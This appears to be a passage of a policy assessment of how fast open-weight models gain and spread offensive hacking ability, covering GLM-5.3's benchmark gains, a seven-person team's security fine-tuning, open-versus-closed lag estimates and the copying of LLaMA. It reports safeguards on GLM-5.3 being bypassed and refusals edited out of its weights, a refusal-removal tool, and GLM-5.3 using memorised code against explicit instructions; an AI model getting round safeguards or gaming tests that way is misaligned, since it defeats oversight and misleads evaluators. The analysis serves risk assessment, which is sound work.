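Z.ai used reinforcement learning in *environments*, simulated workspaces for practising tasks. It applied the recipe it had used for GLM-5.2 to a larger and more varied set of environments. In one, the model had to find out why an engineer's training software had slowed down, speed it up and prove that the output hadn't got worse.

Z.ai needed more training environments than its developers could build, so it had AI agents build them. A separate agent checked that each task was solvable and graded the attempts. Z.ai used this agent's judgments only if the agent accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data, and its model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives no figure for computing power.

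Part of the model's hacking ability was deliberate, though Z.ai calls it "emergent". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had the model practise security tasks to get better at finding flaws. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, Z.ai had not intended such a large improvement in *exploiting* flaws (turning them into working attacks). If the developer didn't foresee that gain, an outside assessor in June could hardly have estimated its size.

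### Scores before and after

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Who tested GLM-5.2 | Who tested GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | not named | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench: steps towards a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% | probably government institutes | Z.ai |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit: working attacks, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | not named | Z.ai |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | not named | Z.ai |
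| DeepSWE: software engineering | 46.2% | 66.9% | apparently Z.ai | Z.ai |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, August version | 53 | 60 | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis |

In CyberGym, a model receives a program's source code and a short description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The benchmark contains 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. When *CyberGym* was published, the best systems solved about 20% of the tasks. GLM-5.3 failed about a third fewer tasks than GLM-5.2, a far larger difference than chance would produce on a test of this size.

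ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model can earn up to 16 flags for each flaw, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2, but the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Z.ai's footnotes describe how it ran GLM-5.3 but don't mention running GLM-5.2. The GLM-5.2 score probably comes from the US and UK government institutes, which ran ExploitBench on another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July. Z.ai also combined the flags GLM-5.3 earned across three revisions of each task. If the GLM-5.2 score came from single runs, some of the 30-point gain comes from the scoring, much as retries raised the hacking scores in the Qwen experiment.

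The ExploitGym results suggest that a difference in scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Giving GLM-5.2 three times as long added 10 working attacks, while the further training added 76 within the shorter limit. But Z.ai adjusted its "two hours" for how fast each model produces text, and GLM-5.2 is not among the models that its footnote lists as tested this way.

Outside evidence confirms that the model improved, at least in coding. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second and GLM-5.2 fifth on FrontierSWE, a set of long software projects run by the company Proximal. GLM-5.3 also scored 7 points higher than GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index. But it cost $0.68 per task, compared with $0.44 for GLM-5.2, so someone with a fixed budget would get less than the full gain.

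### What a better scaffold had already achieved

GLM-5.2's score on CyberGym also rose without retraining. In July, a month before GLM-5.3 appeared, Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reported 84.8% for GLM-5.2 inside the company's own security scaffold, in which several agents analyse code and check one another's work. That is level with the score Z.ai later reported for the retrained model in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding scaffold.

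| | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's figures | 68.7% | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| In a security company's or team's scaffold | 84.0% (Tencent) | 84.8% (Tencent) | 95.0% (NSFOCUS) |

GLM-5.2 scored 8.5 points higher than GLM-5.1 in Z.ai's figures but only 0.8 points higher in Tencent's scaffold. The scaffold had apparently already corrected most of the mistakes that the newer model avoided. Tencent had also restricted internet access more tightly between the two tests, which may have lowered the second score slightly. An assessor who added the scaffold's gain on GLM-5.1, about 15 points, to GLM-5.2's score of 77.2% would have predicted 92.5%, nearly 8 points too high.

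The 95.0% is the security company NSFOCUS's own claim for its agent built on GLM-5.3. It suggests that further training and a specialist scaffold can still work well together. But NSFOCUS used a different scaffold from Tencent's, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the new model.

### The delay before Z.ai released the weights

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it held back the weights and set aside two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, customers could use the model only as an online service. Selected security partners got access to the more sensitive functions. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI says that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

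The weights came out on 25 August, after 11 days and three days ahead of schedule. The licence, which noze's second *GLM-5.3* article examines, lets people modify and fine-tune the model. Only companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $10 billion must first pass a security review by Z.ai. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public.

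A delay gives defenders time to repair flaws that the model can find, but 11 days is very little time. On 18 August, Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 flaws that the company and its partners had found in open-source software, and 2,383 of them were still confidential. The delay also did not affect access to GLM-5.2, so anyone with the means to run similar training on it could have started in June.

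### A seven-person team's attempt

Few people have those means, so it matters what a small group can do. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W et al., preprint, September 2026) reports that a self-described independent team of seven fine-tuned three of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models for security work.

The team built tasks that a computer could check. Most came from public records of software flaws, which yielded 69,854 working environments. The team added 9,312 hacking puzzles, 12,993 environments based on past repairs to the Linux operating system, and smaller sets that included 374 physical devices. Stronger models, called *teachers*, attempted the tasks. The team kept a record of an attempt, called a *trajectory*, only if the solution worked and an audit found no sign of cheating. It then trained the Qwen models to imitate the remaining 164,269 trajectories, 28,177 of which came from ordinary coding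 tasks.

Teacher models that wrote out their reasoning at length worked best. Li and colleagues name GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Kimi K2.7 in this group, all of them open-weight. The terser reasoning of stronger models, such as Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, did not transfer reliably to students with fewer than about 300 billion parameters. Kimi K3 still supplied most of the examples of writing exploits. Li and colleagues don't say how many trajectories came from each teacher. They also explored ways around closed-model providers' restrictions, but say they left these out of the final pipeline.

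| Starting model | CyberGym before | CyberGym after | Gain in points | Gain on hacking puzzles, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 9.75% | 51.29% | 41.54 | 13.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.51% | 63.24% | 8.73 | 6.70 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29.07% | 50.07% | 21.00 | 11.78 |
| Average | 31.11% | 54.87% | 23.76 | 10.49 |

The abstract gives the average gain on CyberGym as "23.76%", but the table shows that this is in percentage points. The three relative gains average about 170%, mostly because the first model started so low. Neither average represents the best model, which improved by less than 9 points.

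On 65 tasks that all six models solved, the trained versions used 13% to 18% fewer reasoning tokens, so the extra capability did not come from longer reasoning. The first model also relied less on trial and error after training. On a sample of 200 tasks, it submitted more than one answer in 49 cases before training and 7 afterwards.

### How far to trust the preprint

Li and colleagues say that their best model, at 63.24%, ranked tenth on CyberGym's official leaderboard on 1 September. Public accounts of the leaderboard from August are too early to confirm the ranking, but they list higher scores. *Китайското ИИ решение с отворен код е трето в света по сигурност*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reports that the third-placed system had a score of 90.8% on 5 August using a single open model. On 18 August the leaderboard had 50 entries, including GLM-5.1 at 68.7%.

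Little is known about the team, which works under the name Vera Praxis Lab. The first author gives a full name, Zongjie Li, and a security researcher of that name was the first author of a 2025 conference paper that the preprint cites. The other six give only initials for their surnames. Their names are probably pseudonyms, because the first names match those of six of the seven astronauts in NASA's Mercury programme and the preprint's subtitle calls the team the "Cyber Mercury Seven".

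The results may also overstate how well the training generalises. CyberGym tests models on known flaws in public software, and the largest part of the training data came from public records of such flaws. Li and colleagues removed projects that appear in public benchmarks from their ordinary coding tasks, but they don't describe doing the same for the tasks based on flaw records. If the training data included some of CyberGym's flaws, part of the gain comes from memorisation. The team promises to publish its trajectories, which would let others check for overlap and repeat the training.

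Li and colleagues also ran GLM-5.3 on CyberGym themselves and got 80.6%, almost 4 points below Z.ai's figure. They limited each attempt to four hours, whereas Z.ai set no limit, and they used a later version of Claude Code. Kimi K3 scored 82.9% in their tests, ahead of GLM-5.3, although it trails GLM-5.3 in Z.ai's table. So the choice of test settings can change a score by half as much as GLM-5.3's reported gain over GLM-5.2.

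### What a developer has that an outsider lacks

The team recorded $36,070 in spending, 93% of it for running the teachers and filtering their work. This total covers only an early phase that Li paid for himself, before an unnamed institution began to support the project, and it excludes the training of the final models. The settings in the preprint imply that the team trained on 16 or 32 chips at a time, but the preprint doesn't specify the type of chip or the training time, so the full cost is unknown. The institution's support also means the team was less independent than its description of itself suggests.

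The work was also much smaller in scale than Z.ai's. The largest model in the main experiment has about a sixth as many parameters as GLM-5.2. Software can run GLM-5.2 slowly on a machine with about 25 gigabytes of memory, according to noze, but training a model that size takes far more hardware. Z.ai already had that hardware, along with working training software, detailed knowledge of what the model had learned and a way to produce environments in bulk.

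The training method also matters. Z.ai's model learned from its own attempts, so it could be rewarded for a solution no other model had found. Li and colleagues relied on imitation, which requires someone else to solve the task first. On 55 difficult V8 exploits, their teachers repeatedly got stuck, and a human expert had to step in an average of 3.6 times per task. Outsiders without such an expert would have had far fewer examples to train on.

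The gap is clearest in exploitation. None of the team's three main models reached the two highest of ExploitBench's five levels. In a separate experiment, training another Qwen model on exploit examples raised its score from 12.96% to 19.05%, a gain of 6 points, compared with about 30 for GLM-5.3. The models and amounts of training differ too much for a precise comparison, but the team's success on CyberGym clearly did not carry over fully to the harder task.

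Further training by outsiders can also make a model worse. Li and colleagues tested two models that other developers had trained further from the same Qwen model. On one collection of hacking puzzles, the original solved 19.68%, one descendant 23.40% and the other 4.79%. The weaker result doesn't lower the credited figure C*.

For many attackers, training a small model would be a waste of effort anyway, because choosing a better free model would help them more than training on 164,269 trajectories. Qwen3.8-27B as downloaded beat both of the other Qwen models even after their training. In the same tests, DeepSeek-V4 Flash as downloaded scored 70.74%, more than any of the team's models. The exception is an attacker whose hardware can run only a small model.

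Well-funded companies fall between the two cases. The security firm Dream, which has raised $412 million, trained a specialised model on "thousands of real vulnerability research trajectories", according to The National's *Dream says its platform has been ranked 'most powerful cyber-defence AI' globally* (2026). Dream claims that the model and its scaffold together score 96.6% on CyberGym. The article doesn't say which model Dream started from, so we can't tell from the score how much training adds to an open-weight base. Dream's example does suggest that a company can pay for serious specialist training without developing general-purpose models.

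### What to credit the original model with

In the summer of 2026, AISI tested the version of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai had released. If Z.ai's account is right, that test understated what the same base could reach by August with further training, probably by a wide margin on exploitation. The improvement came well within the six months that the European Code normally allows between a developer's reports. An assessor using the forecast version of the assumption in June should have allowed for such a gain, since Z.ai was an obvious candidate to produce it.

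A criminal group holding GLM-5.2 in June could not necessarily have produced GLM-5.3 by August. The small team's results suggest that such a group could train a model to reproduce known flaws better, if it has good data and works on a smaller model. They give little support for assuming it could match Z.ai's gains in exploitation. But OpenAI's failure to improve gpt-oss much at hacking doesn't prove that such gains were out of reach, because OpenAI trained it on only 264 challenges.

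Once Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the group could download it, so the developer's next release is one of the enhancements to plan for with an open-weight model. If a model is leaked instead, its developer will probably keep later versions private, and the thief has to supply the data, environments and hardware for further training. A state may be able to do that, but a small criminal group would more likely be limited to scaffolds, retries and modest fine-tuning.

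## Tests of how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Two months after GLM-5.2, Z.ai released a much better model that anyone could download. Assessors estimate how soon such releases will make a given ability publicly available by measuring the *lag*, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it.

Suppose the best closed models solve 30% of some test tasks in January, 40% in March and 50% in June (invented figures). An open-weight model released in August that solves 40% is five months behind, because closed models reached that level in March. If it solves 45%, no closed model matches it exactly, so a tester can compare it with one of the nearest or draw a line through the closed models' scores to estimate when they reached 45%. The line reaches 45% in mid-April, so the lag is about three and a half months.

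The measured lag also depends on which release date the tester uses. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so the model's lag is up to 11 days shorter if the tester counts to the online release.

### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag closed ones in hacking ability. It gave both the same 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. AISI rated 18 as suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, and 8 as requiring more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI compared the average success rates.

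GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

AISI's other main test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until stalling at step 11. AISI can't tell from such a stall whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

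The headline figure of four to seven months combines GLM-5.2's results on the two tests and doesn't fit every leading open-weight model. In the network attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the closed models best at hacking, so DeepSeek trailed the best closed models by more than seven months on that test. But AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks.

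AISI's internal tests found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months. The gap in scores that year could be large. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40% of hacking puzzles in one test, compared with 74% for GPT-5. According to NIST, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, was only a modest improvement on V3.1.

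AISI did no elicitation specific to the open-weight models. Better elicitation might have raised the closed models' scores as well, so the lag between fully enhanced models could be shorter or longer than AISI's figure.

### What the same result costs

The open-weight models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost an average of $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. On tasks that both DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI based these costs on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so users may pay more or less.

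A model with a low price per token can still be expensive per result. In the 2025 tests that TechRepublic describes, GPT-5-mini did at least as well as DeepSeek V3.1 and cost about 35% less on average, because DeepSeek needed more steps and retries. AISI's 2026 figures avoid this problem because they include only tasks that both models solved reliably.

The price difference matters most when an attacker can retry. At the prices given earlier for a 100-million-token run, $85 buys one run of Opus 4.5 or about 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro. A lag calculated at equal spending could therefore be shorter than AISI's, at least for attacks on a private copy of the target.

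### The American estimates

In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, estimated from its own tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models (CAISI, 2026). AISI estimated a five-month gap on short hacking tasks. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because CAISI's covers general capability, including science, mathematics and software engineering.

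CAISI combines the results of many tests into a single score. Its method draws on *item response theory*, a statistical approach that uses the pattern of successes and failures to estimate how able each model is and how difficult each task is. A difference of 400 points on CAISI's scale corresponds to ten times the odds of solving a task:

odds = chance of success ÷ chance of failure

stronger model's odds = weaker model's odds × 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

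If a model solves a task 20% of the time, its odds are 0.25. A model scoring 400 points higher has odds of 2.5 on the same task, or a success rate of about 71%. The single score lets CAISI compare models tested on different benchmarks, but it can hide large differences in performance between subjects.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2. But in hacking it was similar to Opus 4.6, released only four months before it, which agrees with AISI's result on short tasks.

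When Kimi K3 appeared a month later, the two institutes tested it together and found that it was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The exact ExploitBench scores in this table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
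| ExploitBench flaws on which the model took full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, so the other nine averaged about step 15. The two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten runs. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but how often is very uncertain. UK AISI / CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given initial access. They did not give its lag behind closed models in months, and they based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone.

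The Decoder suggests that *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, explains why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than its general benchmark results would imply. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude outputs would contain few examples of advanced hacking to learn from. The accusation is unproven, but if it is right, open-weight models that rely on distillation will lag further in hacking than in ordinary coding.

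Estimates from other organisations fall in the same range. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models generally trailed closed ones by about four months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found open models about 5.7 months behind in hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

### Tests of GLM-5.3

In July, AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the large advances that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and three organisations soon tested it.

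In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far and about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

The security research firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios, each with several stages that depend on one another. The model completed three at least once and refused none. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical.

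Irregular's earlier results allow the lag to be calculated from the first success instead of an average score. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on these scenarios at the end of 2025, and that closed models began to solve some in early 2026. GLM-5.2 solved none. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one, which puts the lag at roughly four to six months. This measure shows when a capability first appears, but a single lucky run can determine the date.

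Anthropic had GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview try to build complete attacks on the ExploitBench flaws. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. On 100 tasks from a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports 6% for Mythos Preview and zero for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GLM-5.2 had also scored zero.

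Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has called for regulation, so it has an interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous. But its result fits CAISI's, because Mythos Preview was about four months old when Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

By then Mythos Preview was no longer the best closed model. CAISI scored it at 57.2% on ExploitBench in early July, and the leading US models averaged 76.2% later that month. An open-weight model can therefore match a famous closed model and still be well behind the newest ones.

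*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its tests, also reports that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Anthropic then edited the weights to remove most of the refusals. According to Tom's Hardware, the edited model refused 6% of harmful requests, and Kumari adds that it could still do most of its normal work. Refusals therefore add almost nothing to the lag between open-weight and closed models.

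### DeepSeek and OpenAI's restricted model

A November 2026 comparison suggests that the gap can be small even when the closed model is available only to approved partners. Vals, which evaluates AI models, built two simulated company networks. In the first, the model had to break in through a public website. In the second, it had to break into one company's network to reach another's. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, citing WIRED, reports that a DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the goals and OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak about 81%.

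the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* explains that both figures are averages over the two networks. In the harder scenario, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals (87%) and DeepSeek 21 (68%). If Vals gave both scenarios equal weight, DeepSeek must have scored about 78% in the easier one and OpenAI's model about 75%. The 8-point difference in the averages would then combine a small DeepSeek lead on the easier network with a deficit of 19 points on the harder one.

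A run with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model, so an attacker could make roughly 6 to 23 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with the closed model. Vals tested only two networks, though, and converting its scores into a lag would require results for older closed models on the same networks.

### Why the estimates differ

| Open-weight model | Tester | Ability | Lag in months |
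|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General | about 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Network attack | more than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Network attack | just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Hacking | about 4 |
| Open models as a group | Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 |
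| Open models as a group | Epoch AI | General | about 4 |

Open-weight models usually trail closed ones by more on long tasks than on short ones. Both models AISI tested had a longer lag in the network attack than on short tasks, and DeepSeek fell behind in Vals' harder scenario. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found the model strongest on short, self-contained tasks.

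Small differences in reliability at each step can make a large difference to whether a model completes a long task. Suppose one model succeeds at each step 98% of the time and another 95% of the time, a difference that is hard to detect on a single step. If an attack needs 32 successful steps in a row, the first model completes it 52% of the time (0.98³²) and the second only 19% of the time (0.95³²). Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the effect is usually weaker. Irregular still attributes most of the remaining gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models to reliability and efficiency over long runs, and less to basic security knowledge.

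**Token limits.** Lyptus Research measured how the token budget affects a model's *time horizon*, which is how long human experts need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon was 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder.

Lyptus found that the best models' time horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Going from 3.1 to 10.5 hours takes about 1.76 doublings, so using five times as many tokens raised the time horizon as much as about ten months of progress would at that rate. That is longer than Lyptus's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. A tester who gave an open-weight model the larger budget and a closed model the smaller one could therefore find no lag.

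Equal token budgets don't fully solve the problem, because one model may benefit more from extra tokens than another. AISI checked for this by running a larger set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models. On those tasks, at least, the budget changed the lag much less than it changed GPT-5.3 Codex's score in the Lyptus study.

**Memorised code.** Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws deliberately added to open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that code the model reproduced from memory contributed to the answer in about 80% of the successful runs that the firm examined. A model that has memorised the original program can find the added flaw by comparing the two versions. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, and the model kept doing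 it in separate tests that explicitly forbade it.

Not all of the successes in that 80% were false, because in some runs the remembered code only supported a conclusion that the model had already reached. Irregular has also seen closed models use remembered code, so memorisation distorts the measured lag only if it helps one group of models more than the other.

Private tests reduce the problem. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on a well-known public coding test and by 36 on the private one. The two tests involve different tasks, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference.

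Private tests don't always favour closed models, however. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) tested models on ten unpublished flaws that his team had found, including one that allowed an attacker to take over accounts at a large American bank. GLM 5.1, then only a few weeks old, did better than Opus 4.6, which was released in February, but worse than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The result against Opus 4.6 would put the lag at about two months at most, but ten flaws are too few to settle the matter, and AISI and CAISI later found that only the newer GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6.

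**Scaffolds and prompts.** GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench when CAISI tested it with its own version of the testing software. Two weeks later, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% in the joint test of Kimi K3. The 3-point difference is more than a third of the gap by which GLM-5.2 trailed Kimi K3.

In CAISI's mathematics tests, the prompt affected scores more than the choice of model did. CAISI used a short instruction from Z.ai about how to set out the answer, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. The five models it compared scored within 4 points of one another on each of the three tests. A tester who left out the instruction for one model might have concluded that it was months behind the others.

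Refusals can have a similar effect, so CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters, for its tests. It did not remove the refusals trained into any of the models, including GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.2 never refused in the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked.

### What a lag can't measure

Each open-weight release combines a base model with any further training by its developer, and the lag doesn't separate the effects of the two. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost four times as many as GLM-5.2, so its higher scores may come from its size, its later training or both. The comparison between GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 is an exception, because *GLM-5.3* reports that the two models share a base.

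Even there, the lag alone would be misleading. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind closed models in June and GLM-5.3 about four months behind in August. The closed models had improved in the meantime, so Z.ai's further training was worth roughly two months of progress at the frontier.

The lag can also shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. Suppose the best open-weight model always has half the time horizon of the best closed one. Its lag then equals the time closed models take to double their horizon. Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019, but 5.7 months since 2024. Moving from the slower rate to the faster one would cut the lag from 9.8 months to 5.7, even though the open-weight model still had half the horizon. Some of the fall in the lag from 6–10 months to 4–7 may therefore reflect faster progress by closed models.

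The lag is most useful to an assessor for setting the latest date by which the public has a capability. Once an open-weight model matches Opus 4.6 in a standard test, the public has that capability, whether it came from a new base or from better training. The public may have had it earlier, because someone could have enhanced an older model in a way the testers didn't try. GLM-5.2 in Tencent's scaffold reached GLM-5.3's reported CyberGym score a month before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which a lag calculated from the two releases would miss.

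The lag therefore doesn't measure how quickly enhancements spread, which is the figure required to support the premise about quick copying. To measure that, a researcher would have to keep the model fixed and record the time between a technique's publication and the first time someone else got it working on that model.

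## Records of how quickly enhancements are copied

How soon someone can improve a model that is already public depends on four intervals, which accounts of fast copying often run together:

- *Discovery time* runs from the day people can use a model until someone finds an enhancement that works on it.
- *Publication delay* runs from the discovery until the finder describes it in public.
- *Copying time* runs from publication until somebody else gets the enhancement working.
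- *Packaging time* runs from publication until an unskilled user can install and run it.

Suppose a company spends five weeks finding a better scaffold for the code-writing model in the library example, keeps it private for six months, and then publishes it, and a stranger copies it in two days (these figures are invented). A news story would report that copying took two days, although the public got the improvement more than seven months after the company started work on it.

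The table lists the cases with the best-documented dates. It mixes copying times and packaging times. The LLaMA times start from the leak of the weights because most of the techniques applied to the model were older than the leak.

| Original | Public copy or successor | Time between | How close it came | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA weights, leaked 3 March 2023 | Dalai, 12 March 2023 | 9 days | The same model, compressed | An independent developer |
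| The same leak | Alpaca, 13 March 2023 | 10 days | Level with an OpenAI model on everyday requests, according to its makers | Stanford University |
| The same leak | Vicuna, 30 March 2023 | 27 days | 92% of ChatGPT's score, with GPT-4 as judge | Researchers from several universities |
| OpenAI's Deep Research, 2 February 2025 | Open-source DeepResearch, 4 February 2025 | 2 days | 82% of the original's score | Hugging Face |
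| The same product | DR Tulu, 18 November 2025 | 289 days | A training recipe for similar agents, not a direct copy | Ai2 |
| Claude Code's source code, exposed 31 March 2026 | Copies on GitHub, the same day | Hours | The code itself | Many developers |
| A method for removing refusals, June 2024 | A one-command tool, November 2025 | About 17 months | The same kind of result with far less skill | An independent developer |

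### Leaked weights

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered it to researchers who applied for access. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone leaked the model on 3 March, a week after applications opened, by posting a file-sharing link on the forum 4chan. By 8 March, Fortune (2023) had reported that anyone could download and alter the model.

Running LLaMA still took specialist hardware. A free program called llama.cpp reduced that requirement by storing each number in the weights with 4 bits instead of 16, which shrank the smallest version of the model from 13.48 gigabytes to about 4. The programmer Willison (2023) recorded what followed in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. By 11 March the model ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, at ten seconds per token. On 12 March another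 developer released Dalai, which let users install and start LLaMA with two typed commands. On 13 March someone ran it on a phone at 26 seconds per token, and a day later it ran on an older phone at one second per token.

People therefore packaged LLaMA before they improved what it could do. At that point it only continued the text it was given, so a user who typed a question might get more questions back. OpenAI had already solved this problem for its own models with *instruction tuning*, which means fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses.

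Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to LLaMA. The team started with 175 human-written examples and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more in the same style, for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on them took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, Alpaca's answer won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89.

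The judges were the five student authors, and the requests were mostly for things like emails and social media posts. An assessor can infer little about harder work from near-equal results on those requests. Taori and colleagues also listed frequent false statements among Alpaca's faults.

Alpaca was released ten days after Meta's LLaMA weights leaked, but the project may not have depended on the leak. Taori and colleagues don't say where they got the weights, and university researchers could apply to Meta for them. Instruction tuning also already existed, so the ten days don't measure how long it took to copy. Outsiders had lacked a strong enough base model that they could train. Much of the work on enhancements for a newly leaked model may therefore be finished before the leak happens.

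Stanford held back Alpaca's weights while it asked Meta for guidance, but immediately published the 52,000 training examples and the recipe. Anyone with Meta's leaked LLaMA weights and about $100 could repeat the training. The Vicuna team built on Alpaca's training code and used some 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Renting cheaper, interruptible computers cut the cost of training a 13-billion-parameter model from around $1,000 to $300, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023).

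Vicuna's headline figure of 92% of ChatGPT's quality came from GPT-4, which compared the two models' answers to 80 questions and gave Vicuna a total of 638 points and ChatGPT 693. But the scores depended on the opponent, because the same Vicuna answers earned 704 points when GPT-4 compared them with Alpaca's. Unmodified LLaMA earned 513 points when compared with Vicuna, which is about 74% of ChatGPT's total.

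A fairer measure is the share of the gap that a copy closes:

share of gap closed = (copy − starting point) ÷ (original − starting point)

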